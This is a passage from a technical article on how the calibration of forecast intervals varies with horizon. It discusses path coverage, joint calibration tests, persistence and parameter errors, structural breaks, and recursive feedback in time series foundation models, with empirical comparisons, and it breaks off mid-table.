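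The test detects the fault it is designed for but does not detect the other one. A forecaster who is overconfident at every horizon has no gap, so she will usually pass. The test also rejects calibrated forecasts slightly too often when the correlation is very strong.

Decker and Tresp applied the test to the foundation models and found a significant gap in 82% of 686 model–dataset pairs, where chance would produce about 5%. The share was 61% for datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows and 95% for those with at least 1,000, as one would expect if the test missed many real gaps in the small datasets. They had to leave out 84 further pairs whose datasets contain only one series, because every resample would reproduce the original data. The economist with her single inflation series would have to resample blocks of time instead.

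The 82% is probably somewhat too high. The test assumes that series are independent, but series in one dataset often share shocks. If a storm slows traffic at every station in Seattle, it distorts coverage at the same horizons throughout the dataset, and resampling stations makes this look like a lasting difference between horizons. The 14 models were also tested on the same datasets, so the 686 results amount to far fewer independent findings. Even so, shared shocks would have to be very common to raise the figure from 5% to 82%.

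### From single horizons to the whole path

The outcomes at all horizons from one forecast origin form a *path*. *Path coverage* is the share of origins at which every outcome on the path falls inside its interval. Wolf and Wunderli note in *Bootstrap joint prediction regions* that statisticians had rather neglected the problem of containing an entire path with a chosen probability.

For twelve 90% intervals, path coverage is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%, if errors at different horizons are independent. It is 90% if a forecast always misses at either every horizon or none. The table gives values between these two cases for normal errors with the same correlation between every pair of horizons.

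| Correlation between errors | Path coverage of twelve 90% intervals | Extra width needed for 90% path coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |

All four forecasters are perfectly calibrated at every horizon, so checking one horizon at a time cannot tell them apart. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the distributions at single horizons do not determine the probabilities of events that depend on the path.

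A user can still guarantee 90% path coverage without knowing the correlation. If each of the twelve intervals misses with probability 0.1/12, the chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, 10%. Each interval then needs a nominal level of 99.2%, which makes it about 60% wider than a 90% interval if errors are normal. These intervals are almost exactly right for independent horizons but much too wide for strongly correlated ones. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) makes the same criticism, since intervals for successive periods are usually correlated.

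Such intervals are also hard to obtain and to check. Many foundation models output only quantiles from 10% to 90%, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn against extrapolating beyond the levels used in training. A calibrated 99.2% interval should miss about once in 120 forecasts, so ten years of monthly forecasts are barely enough to check its calibration. Counting complete paths directly is better, although paths from neighbouring months overlap heavily and ten years contain only ten that don't overlap.

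Some users can tolerate a few misses. For them, Wolf and Wunderli's method can limit the probability that the intervals miss in k or more periods, where the user chooses k. With twelve independent 90% intervals, 28% of paths have no misses and 89% have at most two.

### Checking joint calibration

Path coverage checks one set of intervals. If a model issues simulated paths, the evaluator can also check whether the actual path looks like one of them. She uses a rule to turn each path into a single number, called a pre-rank, then ranks the actual path's pre-rank among those of the simulated paths. Over many origins, these ranks should be evenly spread, as PITs should be at a single horizon.

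*Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) proposes two such rules and applies them to temperature paths at Berlin Tegel Airport. The first ranks a path's value at each horizon and averages the ranks. The second, band depth, measures how central the path is among the others.

The average rank can reveal that a forecast wrongly treats horizons as independent. Suppose the simulated paths vary independently over twelve months, but actual inflation stays high or low all year. Then 95% of the simulated paths have an average rank between about 0.34 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, because their high and low months offset each other. If the actual months move together perfectly, two-thirds of the actual average ranks fall outside that range. The histogram is then strongly U-shaped, even if the separate histogram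 for each horizon is flat.

Other faults barely affect the average rank, so *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* recommends using several pre-ranks, which the forecaster chooses based on what she wants to learn. For inflation, she might rank the highest monthly value or the largest change between months.

Knüppel and colleagues use scores instead. For the energy score, the evaluator splits the simulated paths into two halves and computes the actual path's average distance from the paths in the first half. She then computes the same average for each path in the second half and records the share of second-half paths whose average is no larger than the actual path's. Across many forecasts, these shares should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, outcomes lie further from the forecasts than the simulated paths do, so the model is overconfident.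 The log score works similarly but needs a formula for the joint density, which many models that simulate paths don't provide.

A simpler version, the entropy test, checks only whether the score matches, on average, the value expected under the model's forecasts. The next table gives detection rates at the 5% level for ten quantities and 200 periods. The quantities that Knüppel and colleagues simulated were different variables, but they could equally be one variable at ten horizons.

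| Fault in the forecasts | Average rank | Energy score, shares | Energy score, entropy test | Log score, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Standard deviations about 9% too small | 11% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Correlations of 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 47% | 58% | 8% | 97% |
| Tails too thin | 14% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The simulated periods were independent, so paths from overlapping forecasts would give lower rates.

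The entropy test can miss faults that cancel out over time. For the vector autoregression with constant parameters, it found no significant miscalibration at any horizon, while the test on the shares rejected calibration at all five. The model had underestimated uncertainty before the mid-1980s and overestimated it in the calmer decades that followed. Plotting the results by date shows this change.

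Another weakness of the energy score, when applied to a path, is that large errors dominate the distance. The ARIMA model's typical error for US inflation was about five times as large at twelve months as at one, so the twelve-month error has about 27 times as much weight in the squared distance. Dividing the outcomes and forecasts at each horizon by a typical error for that horizon, fixed in advance, gives the horizons more equal weight.

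### Which decisions depend on the path

Perez-Diaz and colleagues match forecasting tasks to the kind of forecast they require. A manufacturer that sets a temperature alarm for each minute of a furnace's operation needs only intervals that are calibrated at each horizon separately, whereas someone planning dam releases needs a band that is calibrated for the whole week at once.

A limit that must never be exceeded also requires path coverage, but only on one side. Suppose a department sets aside enough each month to cover that month's costs with 95% probability and can't carry money over. The chance of at least one overrun in a year is 46% if the months are independent and 5% if they move together. To keep that chance at or below 5% in either case, the department would need to budget for the 99.6% quantile every month.

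Stock that a shop orders once for a season depends on the path in another way. High demand in one month can offset low demand in the next, so the stock needed depends on total demand. If demand in each of six months has a standard deviation of 10 units, the extra stock needed to meet total demand with 95% probability is about 40 units if the months are independent and 99 if they move together. Adding up the six monthly 95% quantiles gives 99 extra units in both cases. The shop should therefore obtain a forecast distribution for the total and check its calibration against past totals, as it would at a single horizon.

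A telecom operator that can adjust its capacity at every interval only needs forecasts that are calibrated at each horizon, because one busy interval doesn't use up the capacity for the next. If it planned with a band meant to cover the whole day, it would pay for capacity it rarely needs.

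## Finding why calibration changes with horizon

When coverage is good at one month but poor at twelve, the evaluator needs to find out why, because different causes need different corrections. The signs of the coverage errors and the way coverage changes from one horizon to the next help narrow down the cause. Time of day is the first explanation to rule out. It produced the apparent horizon effect that *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found in hourly traffic forecasts.

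### A small error in persistence

The simplest example is a first-order autoregression, a series that keeps a fixed share φ of its deviation from its average and adds a new shock each period:

$$y_{t+1} = \varphi\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The share φ is the *persistence* of the series. Let the average be zero and the shocks independent and normal with variance 1. Applying the equation h times gives

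$$y_{t+h} = \varphi^h y_t + \varepsilon_{t+h} + \varphi\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1} + \dots + \varphi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

A forecaster who uses the persistence $\hat\varphi$ instead centres her forecast on $\hat\varphi^h y_t$ and states the variance

$$\hat V_h = 1 + \hat\varphi^2 + \dots + \hat\varphi^{2(h-1)} = \frac{1-\hat\varphi^{2h}}{1-\hat\varphi^2}.$$

Her actual error is the sum of the true shocks plus $(\varphi^h - \hat\varphi^h)\,y_t$, because her forecast has the wrong centre. Since $y_t$ has variance $1/(1-\varphi^2)$, the variance of her errors over many origins is

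$$V_h = \frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2} + \frac{(\varphi^h-\hat\varphi^h)^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

Her 90% intervals extend 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of the centre, so their coverage is $2\Phi\big(1.645\sqrt{\hat V_h/V_h}\big)-1$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the true persistence is 0.95 and the forecaster uses 0.90. At one step, she states a variance of 1, and her errors have a variance of 1.03. At twelve steps, she states 4.84, and the variance of her errors is 7.94. Of the missing 3.10, 2.42 comes from shocks lasting longer than she assumes and 0.68 from centring her forecasts in the wrong place. As the horizon grows, her stated variance approaches 5.26, while the true variance approaches 10.26.

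The error can also run the other way. Suppose the true persistence is 0.90 and the forecaster uses a random walk, so that $\hat\varphi = 1$. She takes the size of the shocks from her own one-step errors, whose variance is 2/(1 + φ) = 1.053, and her one-step intervals are therefore calibrated exactly. For longer horizons she multiplies that variance by h, which gives 12.63 at twelve steps. Setting $\hat\varphi = 1$ in the formula for $V_h$ gives the actual variance:

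$$V_h = \frac{2(1-\varphi^h)}{1-\varphi^2},$$

or 7.55 at twelve steps. The stated variance grows without limit, while the actual one levels off at 10.5.

| Horizon | Coverage of 90% intervals: true persistence 0.95, model uses 0.90 | Coverage of 90% intervals: true persistence 0.90, model uses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 87% | 92% |
| 6 | 84% | 94% |
| 12 | 80% | 97% |
| 24 | 77% | 99% |
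| Limit | 76% | 100% |

Neither fault shows up at one step. In the first case, one-step coverage is 89.6%, and an evaluator would need about 37,000 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling that from 90%. The fault shows up at longer horizons because the model applies the wrong persistence again at each step.

To confirm this cause, the evaluator can regress the h-step errors (outcome minus forecast) on the value of the series at the forecast origin. The expected slope is $\varphi^h - \hat\varphi^h$. At twelve steps it is +0.26 in the first case, because the forecasts return to the average too quickly, and −0.72 in the second, because they don't return at all.

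### Uncertainty about the parameters

An estimate of 0.90 is plausible when the true persistence is 0.95. With 120 months of data, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, and least squares tends to underestimate persistence this strong by about 0.03. Many forecasting programs still compute their intervals as if the estimates were exact. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* notes that the ARIMA intervals in a widely used R package account for future shocks but not for uncertainty about the coefficients.

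Ignoring this uncertainty makes intervals too narrow on average. An estimate may be too high or too low, but either mistake adds to the forecast error. In the autoregression, with n past observations and an average that the forecaster also has to estimate, the added variance is approximately

$$\frac{h^2\varphi^{2(h-1)}}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-\varphi^h}{1-\varphi}\right)^2.$$

The first part comes from uncertainty about the persistence and the second from uncertainty about the average. With a persistence of 0.95 and 120 months of data, each part is 0.008 at one month, compared with 1 from the shocks. At twelve months the parts are 0.39 and 0.70, compared with 7.26 from the shocks. The coverage of 90% intervals falls from just under 90% at one month to about 87% at twelve months and 85% far ahead, where only the second of the two parts still matters. The approximation leaves out the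 tendency to underestimate persistence, which would lower coverage further.

Green, Day and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of the first part in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*. When a forecaster applies a one-step model repeatedly, the variance due to estimation is roughly its one-step value multiplied by an amplification factor, which measures how strongly the h-step forecast responds to a small change in the one-step parameters. In the autoregression, this factor is $h^2\varphi^{2(h-1)}$. It reaches 47 at twelve steps, peaks at 57 around step 20 and then falls, because very long forecasts approach the average regardless of the persistence.

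A Bayesian model can allow for parameter uncertainty by averaging over plausible values. That may not be enough, since the Bayesian vector autoregressions that Grob and colleagues tested on US inflation still gave distributions that were too narrow, increasingly so at longer horizons. To see how much of a coverage shortfall parameter uncertainty could explain, the evaluator can simulate many histories from the fitted model, refit the model to each and measure the coverage of the resulting 90% intervals. If coverage stays close to 90% in the simulations but not in the real record, parameter uncertainty is not the main cause.

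### Structural change

A series can also change its behaviour after the forecast origin, and this is more likely over a longer horizon. Suppose that each month there is a 1% chance of a shift so large that intervals issued before it miss every outcome after it. If the forecaster adapts to each shift at once and is otherwise calibrated, her 90% intervals at a horizon of h months capture 0.9 × 0.99<sup>h</sup> of outcomes, which is 89% at one month, 80% at twelve and 71% at twenty-four.

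The first two of these figures are almost the same as those for the underestimated persistence, so the evaluator needs the dates of the misses, as well as coverage, to separate the two causes. A shift in March affects every forecast made before March about March or later, which is one forecast at a horizon of one month and twelve at a horizon of twelve. When the evaluator lines up the forecasts by target month, the misses caused by the shift begin in March at every horizon, fall on the same side and last for about h months at a horizon of h months. A wrong persistence produces misses throughout the record.

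Once the change is in the past, it can have the opposite effect and make intervals too wide. *Foundation or Formula* simulated series whose level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history available to the forecaster. The jump inflated the classical methods' variance estimates, and their 80% intervals captured 97% to 99.9% of outcomes. Intervals from the foundation model TimesFM-3 were about half as wide and captured 83% to 89%. A single break can therefore make a forecaster overconfident before it and underconfident for years afterwards. Over a long record the two errors may cancel, even at a single horizon, so coverage is worth calculating separately for the periods before and after a suspected break. Refitting the model to the later data alone should remove the excess width.

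### Widths taken from one-step or in-sample errors

*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* describes the traditional way to set interval widths. The forecaster measures the model's one-step errors on its training data, then uses a formula to scale them up for longer horizons, and either step can make the widths wrong.

For the Theta method, a simple and successful forecasting rule, the formula for the standard error is

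$$\hat\sigma_h = \hat\sigma_1\sqrt{1+(h-1)\alpha^2},$$

where α is the weight that the method gives to the latest observation when it updates the level of the series. At one step α drops out, so good one-step coverage says nothing about whether the intervals will widen at the right rate. With α = 0.2, the twelve-step interval is 1.2 times as wide as the one-step interval. With α = 0.6, it is 2.2 times as wide.

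Another common rule multiplies the one-step error by √h, which is right for a random walk with independent shocks. For the ARIMA model's US inflation forecasts, this rule would scale the one-month error of 0.36 percentage points to 1.25 at twelve months, but the actual error was 1.87. If the errors were normal, 80% intervals based on the 1.25 figure would contain only 61% of outcomes.

Correlated shocks are one reason why such rules fail. If the shocks to a random walk have correlation ρ from one period to the next, fading geometrically after that, the variance of their sum over h periods is

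$$h\sigma^2\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{h}\right)\rho^k\right].$$

If a forecaster treats the shocks as independent when successive shocks have correlation ρ = 0.3, her 90% intervals capture 90% of outcomes at one step, 85% at two and 79% at twelve. If ρ = −0.3, they partly offset each other and the intervals capture 97% at twelve steps. The sign of the correlation determines whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide at longer horizons. The evaluator can estimate the correlation from the one-step errors, which should be uncorrelated if the model is right.

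In-sample errors are smaller than errors on new data even at one step, because fitting a model adjusts it to the noise in the data. In a regression with k coefficients and n observations, the standard deviation of the in-sample errors is about $\sqrt{(n-k)/(n+k)}$ times that of new errors. With five coefficients, uncorrected 90% intervals capture about 82% of new outcomes when there are 24 observations and about 89% when there are 312.

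This may explain why in-sample errors did well in a large test in the same study. The test compared interval widths based on in-sample errors with widths based on genuine past forecasts, using 14,407 monthly series, each about 25 years long. The in-sample widths had the better continuous ranked probability score in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by more at longer horizons. However, the genuine forecasts covered 72 fewer months, and both versions used one-step errors that the model's own formula then scaled up. A better score also doesn't mean the in-sample intervals had the right coverage. Still, the result suggests that forecasters with long histories should suspect the scaling before the in-sample errors.

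### Feeding forecasts back as inputs

Many time series foundation models predict a fixed number of steps at once, such as 64. To forecast 256 steps, such a model appends its forecast of the first 64 to the observed history, treats the result as data when it predicts the next 64, and repeats. This is called *autoregressive* or *recursive* forecasting. Calibration at long range depends on how much of the uncertainty about the first 64 steps carries over to later ones, and Adler and colleagues describe three ways to carry that uncertainty forward.

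TimesFM 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt pass only a single path, the median or mean forecast, from one block to the next. The next block's intervals don't include the uncertainty in that path, so they start again from the width of a one-step forecast. If a model forecast a random walk in blocks of 64 steps and gave the correct distribution for each block given its input, the coverage of its 80% intervals would fall from 80% at step 64 to 13% at step 65, then recover to 64% by step 128. A sawtooth in coverage that repeats every block is a good sign of this fault.

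Moirai 2.0 instead *branches* over its quantiles, a method Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) introduced because reducing the forecast to its median discards information about uncertainty. The model first predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. It makes nine copies of the history, extends each with a different quantile path and predicts nine quantiles from each copy. This gives 81 candidate values for every new step, and the model takes the nine quantiles of those 81 as its forecast. It then extends the nine copies with the new quantiles and repeats the process, so the number of copies stays at nine.

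Toto 1.0 samples *trajectories*. At each step until the end of the forecast, it draws a random value from the predicted distribution and adds it to the history. It repeats this many times and computes the quantiles at each horizon from the resulting paths. A path that starts high continues from a high value, so the spread between paths can grow as it should.

The differences are large even if the model is perfect. The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals for a random walk when the model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next.

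| Step | Median only | Branching over nine quantiles | Many trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 54% | 63% | 80% |
| 6 | 40% | 47% | 80% |
| 12 | 29% | 35% | 80% |

Branching does only slightly better than passing on the median. The nine quantiles leave out the outer tenths of the distribution, so their variance is only 60% of the true variance, and the method cuts off the tails again each time it reduces 81 values to nine. In this example, the 80% interval stops widening at the third step, at 1.2 times its initial width. By step 12 it should be 3.5 times its initial width. The error would be smaller for series that return to their average than for a random walk.

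With longer blocks, branching cuts the tails less often. For the same random walk and blocks of 64, branching would give 73% coverage at step 65, compared with 13% from passing on the median. Its coverage would fall to 67% by step 128.

### The experiment of Adler and colleagues

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Adler and colleagues tested branching and trajectories on real data. They used TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 to forecast 256 steps of hourly product reviews, daily sales, blood glucose and daily crime reports. They also varied how many steps the models predicted at once, from 16 to 128. A model that predicts 16 steps at a time needs 16 rounds to reach step 256, so it feeds its forecasts back 15 times. If it predicts 128 at a time, it feeds them back only once.

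All the models that fed forecasts back were overconfident. Shorter blocks made them more overconfident with both methods, but much more so with branching. With blocks of 16 or 32, the centered calibration error for branching was often above 0.15, so the intervals contained on average over 15 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have. Trajectories generally had a lower PCE than branching at the same block length, but they took more compute, because the experiment used 100 trajectories where branching needs nine copies.

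The same three models showed no systematic overconfidence on these datasets when forecasting 64 steps, so feedback is a more plausible cause than a general tendency to issue narrow intervals. Varying the block length within a model provides stronger evidence because the model and the data stay the same. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast the whole period without feedback, tended to be better calibrated and showed no clear overconfidence or underconfidence. This comparison is weaker because they also differ from the other models in design and training. The reported errors pool all 256 steps, so they probably understate the error at the longest horizons.

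Adler and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. First, small errors in early blocks compound as the model builds on them, and shorter blocks give them more chances to compound. Second, the models predict each step of a block separately, so a sampled path jumps around more than real data would, and the next block starts from an unrealistic history. The second problem should be worse with longer blocks, which contain more steps that should depend on each other. Since calibration improved with longer blocks, compounding errors seem to have mattered more in this range.

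Sampling may also cause overconfidence. The models output only nine quantiles, and Adler and colleagues drew values by interpolating between them, which does not determine how to sample below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile. If a sampling scheme replaced every draw outside this range with the nearer of the two quantiles, each sampled shock to a random walk would have only 68% of the correct variance. The coverage of 80% intervals would then gradually fall to 71% as the horizon grows, even with thousands of trajectories.

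A second comparison supports the same conclusion but uses very little data. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tests forecasts of second-by-second vehicle counts at a road junction in Romania. The 80% intervals of TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated for forecasts of ten steps, but captured only 7% and 24% of outcomes, respectively, for forecasts of 1,800 steps. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of 80% throughout. Michael and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration at long horizons to long chains of feedback. But the recording lasts about two hours, and the test design allows only two forecasts of 1,800 steps.

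Toto's coverage was off by only seven points at 1,800 steps. Michael and colleagues credit its heavy-tailed predictive distribution, but Toto also samples trajectories, which could explain the result equally well. Running Toto with the same distribution but median-only feedback would separate the two explanations.

### Avoiding feedback

Newer models try to predict more steps at once. TiRex treats the future as a run of missing values and fills them in without using its own forecasts as data. According to the review *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), this prevents errors from propagating. *Toto 2.0* (2026) uses the same idea instead of its predecessor's step-by-step forecasts. For very long horizons, it still forecasts in blocks and passes only the medians from one block to the next, so the sawtooth could return there. The model in *$t_0$* (2026) predicts up to 1,024 steps at once.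 Beyond that, it extends a separate path for each of five quantiles.

These models learn to fill gaps by training on series with hidden stretches. *Timestral* (2026) explains that the pattern of hidden stretches determines which horizons the model is trained on. A model trained mostly on short gaps could therefore be poorly calibrated at long horizons, even without any feedback.

TimesFM-3 also predicts the whole horizon at once, and its calibration still changed somewhat with distance. In the *Foundation or Formula* simulations, its 80% intervals contained 79% of outcomes over the first 12 steps and 76% over steps 25 to 48. Coverage for the automatic ARIMA method fell from 76% to 72%. For one type of series that grew and then levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a decline to 128 by step 48. Such a drift appears as a bias that grows with the horizon, here with negative signed errors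 at most levels.

### Recursive and direct forecasting

The choice between *recursive* and *direct* forecasting is much older than foundation models. A recursive forecaster fits one model for the next step and applies it h times, feeding each forecast back in as input. A direct forecaster fits a separate model for each horizon, for example by regressing inflation on its value twelve months earlier.

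Direct forecasting avoids the compounding in the first autoregression. With enough data, a regression of $y_{t+12}$ on $y_t$ would give the correct coefficient of 0.54 and an error variance of 7.26, regardless of the forecaster's one-step model. The interval widths come from errors at the horizon being forecast, so they don't have to be extrapolated with a formula.

The disadvantage of direct forecasting is that each horizon has less information. Ten years of monthly data contain 108 pairs of months that are twelve months apart, but only nine non-overlapping twelve-month periods. This makes the direct forecaster's estimates noisy, and her in-sample errors may understate the true ones by more at twelve months than at one. Her intervals can then become too narrow at long horizons, as they can with recursion. In the Romanian traffic test, the neural network PatchTST predicted the whole horizon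 directly after training on a short stretch of data, and its 80% intervals captured only about 10% of outcomes at 1,800 steps.

The usual view is that recursive forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts more variance. Green and colleagues show that this isn't always so. Take a linear model that predicts the next value as $b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$. Applying it twice gives

$$\hat y_{t+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_t + b_1 b_2\,y_{t-1}.$$

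With a suitable choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$, the recursive model can match any pair of coefficients that a direct two-step model could have, so it is no less flexible here. For nonlinear models, applying the one-step model repeatedly can move the forecast closer to the truth or further from it. Green and colleagues tried both methods two steps ahead on data from an electricity transformer, using very small neural networks and 50 repetitions. The recursive forecasts were more accurate on average but varied more between repetitions. They measured the errors of point forecasts, so the result concerns calibration only indirectly. The extra variation is uncertainty that an interval based on a single fitted model would leave out.

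Measurement noise can make direct forecasting the better choice. It makes a series look less persistent than it is, and more data doesn't correct this. In the first autoregression, measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 would lower the estimated persistence from 0.95 to 0.90. Green and colleagues found that direct forecasts tend to do better when measurement noise dominates, and recursive forecasts tend to do better when shocks to the series itself dominate.

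Some forecasters combine recursive and direct forecasting by making recursive forecasts first and then modelling their errors directly at each horizon. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) concludes that which strategy works best is an empirical question. An evaluator with access to the model can make both recursive and direct forecasts from the same origins. If only the recursive intervals become too narrow at long horizons, the problem is probably in the one-step model or in how uncertainty is carried from one step to the next.

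### Matching symptoms to causes

Several causes may act at once, so a confirming check should change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage right at h = 1, then falling and levelling off | Persistence too low | Regress h-step errors on the value at the origin; the slope is positive |
| Coverage right at h = 1, then rising towards 100% | Persistence too high | The same regression; the slope is negative |
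| Coverage falling or rising after h = 1, with correlated one-step errors | Correlated shocks treated as independent | Model the correlation and recompute the widths |
| Small shortfall that grows with h, mostly in short histories | Uncertain parameters treated as exact | Refit the model to simulated histories and measure coverage |
| One-sided misses that start at the same target period at every horizon and last about h periods | Structural change after the origin | Compare coverage before and after that date |
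| Intervals too wide for a long time after a break | Past break inflating the estimated variance | Refit using only data from after the break |
| Coverage already too low at h = 1 | Widths from in-sample errors | Compare in-sample errors with those of genuine past forecasts |
| Sudden drops at regular distances, or coverage that worsens with shorter blocks | Forecasts fed back as inputs | Repeat with longer blocks or sampled trajectories |
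| Signed errors that grow with h and have the same sign at most levels | Forecasts drifting away from the outcomes | Plot the average error of the median against the horizon |

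## How calibration has varied with horizon in practice

In published records, calibration has worsened, stayed level or improved as the horizon grew. In one experiment, the direction of change differed between methods that forecast the same series.

### Foundation models up to 64 steps ahead

Adler and colleagues measured the calibration error of five time series foundation models up to 64 steps ahead on six datasets. They moved the forecast origin forward by one, four or eight steps, which gave them from 1,800 forecasts for heart rate to 360,490 for product reviews. The error usually grew with the horizon, but slowly. For reviews, shopping and crime it was still close to or below 0.05 at 64 steps, and for reviews it hardly grew. In Decker and Tresp's benchmark, errors were much larger in the longer tasks, which run to hundreds of steps.

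The length of a time step varies widely across these datasets. The table shows how long 64 steps last in each dataset, and the probabilistic calibration error (PCE) over the whole forecast.

| Dataset | Length of 64 steps | PCE, foundation models | PCE, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 minute | 0.048–0.077 | 0.204 |
| Glucose | 5 hours | 0.031–0.050 | 0.141 |
| Reviews | 2.7 days | 0.012–0.015 | 0.176 |
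| Shopping | 9 weeks | 0.031–0.052 | 0.131 |
| Crime | 9 weeks | 0.014–0.035 | 0.168 |
| Patents | 5.3 years | 0.154–0.259 | 0.247 |

The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a forecast is to calibrate. The one-minute forecasts of heart rate have larger errors than the nine-week forecasts of crime. The patent forecasts, which reach more than five years ahead, are by far the worst, and every model's intervals for them are too narrow. But the patent test period runs only from 2004 to 2014, long enough for only two non-overlapping forecasts of that length. All 83 patent series share those eleven years, so the result may reflect that period more than five-year forecasts in general.

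ARIMA's calibration error was level across distances but high, and its intervals were usually far too wide. The fault may be in the study's ARIMA baseline rather than in ARIMA itself. Adler and colleagues also tested the methods on pure random noise, where a correct 80% interval is about as wide as the middle 80% of the noise. ARIMA's intervals were twice the correct width. Doubling the width of perfect intervals would raise their coverage by about 25 percentage points on average over the four levels tested, and the measured excess was 24 points. *Foundation or Formula* used the same software but did not find this problem. Its automatic ARIMA's 80% intervals captured 78% of outcomes on a simple autoregression. The finding that foundation models are better calibrated than ARIMA at all distances therefore needs repeating with a sounder baseline.

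Calibration declined more clearly with horizon in a smaller experiment. In *AdaPTS*, Benechehab, Feofanov and colleagues (2025) added a trainable component to Moment, a foundation model that gives only point forecasts, so that it would produce distributions. They plotted calibration by horizon for one electricity transformer series, up to 96 hours ahead. Forecasts for the early hours were reasonably calibrated, but those for later hours drifted away from the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

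At later horizons, outcomes exceeded the predicted quantiles more often than they should have. Benechehab and colleagues conclude that the distributions at those horizons were too narrow, but this pattern is a sign of bias instead. The result also comes from a single series, which is too little to show how the method behaves in general.

### Eight methods on the same simulated series

The October 2026 simulations in *Foundation or Formula* allow a cleaner comparison, because every method forecast the same 7,200 series. The series came from nine artificial processes and had histories of 24 to 200 observations. In a protocol written before any forecasts were made, *Foundation or Formula* predicted that the intervals of the foundation model TimesFM-3 would capture too few outcomes, and that the shortfall would grow with the horizon. This didn't happen within the planned 12 steps. When a follow-up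 experiment extended the forecasts to 48 steps, the coverage of the model's 80% intervals did fall.

| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 78.8% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 78.1% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 76.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 80.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 77.9% | 79.0% | 78.4% |
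| Theta | 73.1% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| Average of Theta, smoothing and ARIMA | 78.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

With 7,200 independent series, the standard error of each figure is about half a percentage point at most, so chance can't explain falls of three to seven points. The difficulty of the series can't explain them either, since the Theta method's coverage moved towards 80% on the same data. The seasonal naive rule, which repeats the last observed cycle, had the best coverage over the first year (steps 1 to 12) but was among the worst by the end, so an evaluator who chose a method by its first-year coverage could easily have picked it.

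The average coverage of exponential smoothing looks the most stable, but it combines large errors that offset each other. In the original 12-step experiment, its 80% intervals contained only 62% of outcomes for a drifting series whose changes are correlated, and 99% for series with a past jump in level. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 70% for the drifting series. Results for the later blocks are reported only as averages over all nine processes, so coverage could have declined on some of them even though the average was stable.

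The design of the simulation also affected coverage. Over the first 12 steps, TimesFM-3's coverage was 81.4% in the original experiment and 78.8% in the follow-up. This 2.6-point difference is nearly as large as TimesFM-3's decline from the first block to the last. Both experiments used the same nine processes, but the longer forecasts in the follow-up changed where some events, such as a slowdown in growth, occurred in the series.

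### Asylum applications: intervals that became too wide

Calibration can also worsen because the forecaster becomes too cautious. Zens and Bijak (2026), in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, forecast monthly applications in each of the 27 EU countries up to six months ahead. They fitted their models to a 113-month window of data, made the forecasts, moved the window forward a month and repeated this until they had 100 forecasts per country at each horizon. The one-month forecasts cover June 2017 to September 2025, which includes the collapse in applications at the start of the pandemic.

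The table gives the average share of outcomes below each predicted quantile. Small countries often have months with very few applications, so Zens and Bijak counted an outcome equal to the quantile as half below it.

| Horizon | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.2% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 90.4% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| 3 months | 2.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 47.6% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 98.7% |
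| 6 months | 1.9% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 50.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

At one month, calibration was very good on average. By six months, the interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile, which should capture 80% of outcomes, captured about 90%. The median remained accurate, so the problem was that the interval was too wide. A reception agency that prepared for the 95% quantile six months ahead would have run short in 3% of months instead of the planned 5%, and would have paid for more empty beds than it intended.

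Zens and Bijak suggest that their models let uncertainty accumulate too quickly. The models treat the logarithm of the application rate as a random walk, whose variance keeps growing, while real application numbers may tend to return to a typical level. This would explain the coverage in the middle of the distribution but not in its tails. If the six-month distributions were normal on the log scale and simply too wide, they would have to be about 27% too wide for their 80% intervals to cover 90% of outcomes. The next table compares the coverage that such distributions would give with the actual coverage.

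| Nominal level | Actual coverage at 6 months | Coverage if simply 27% too wide |
|---|---|---|
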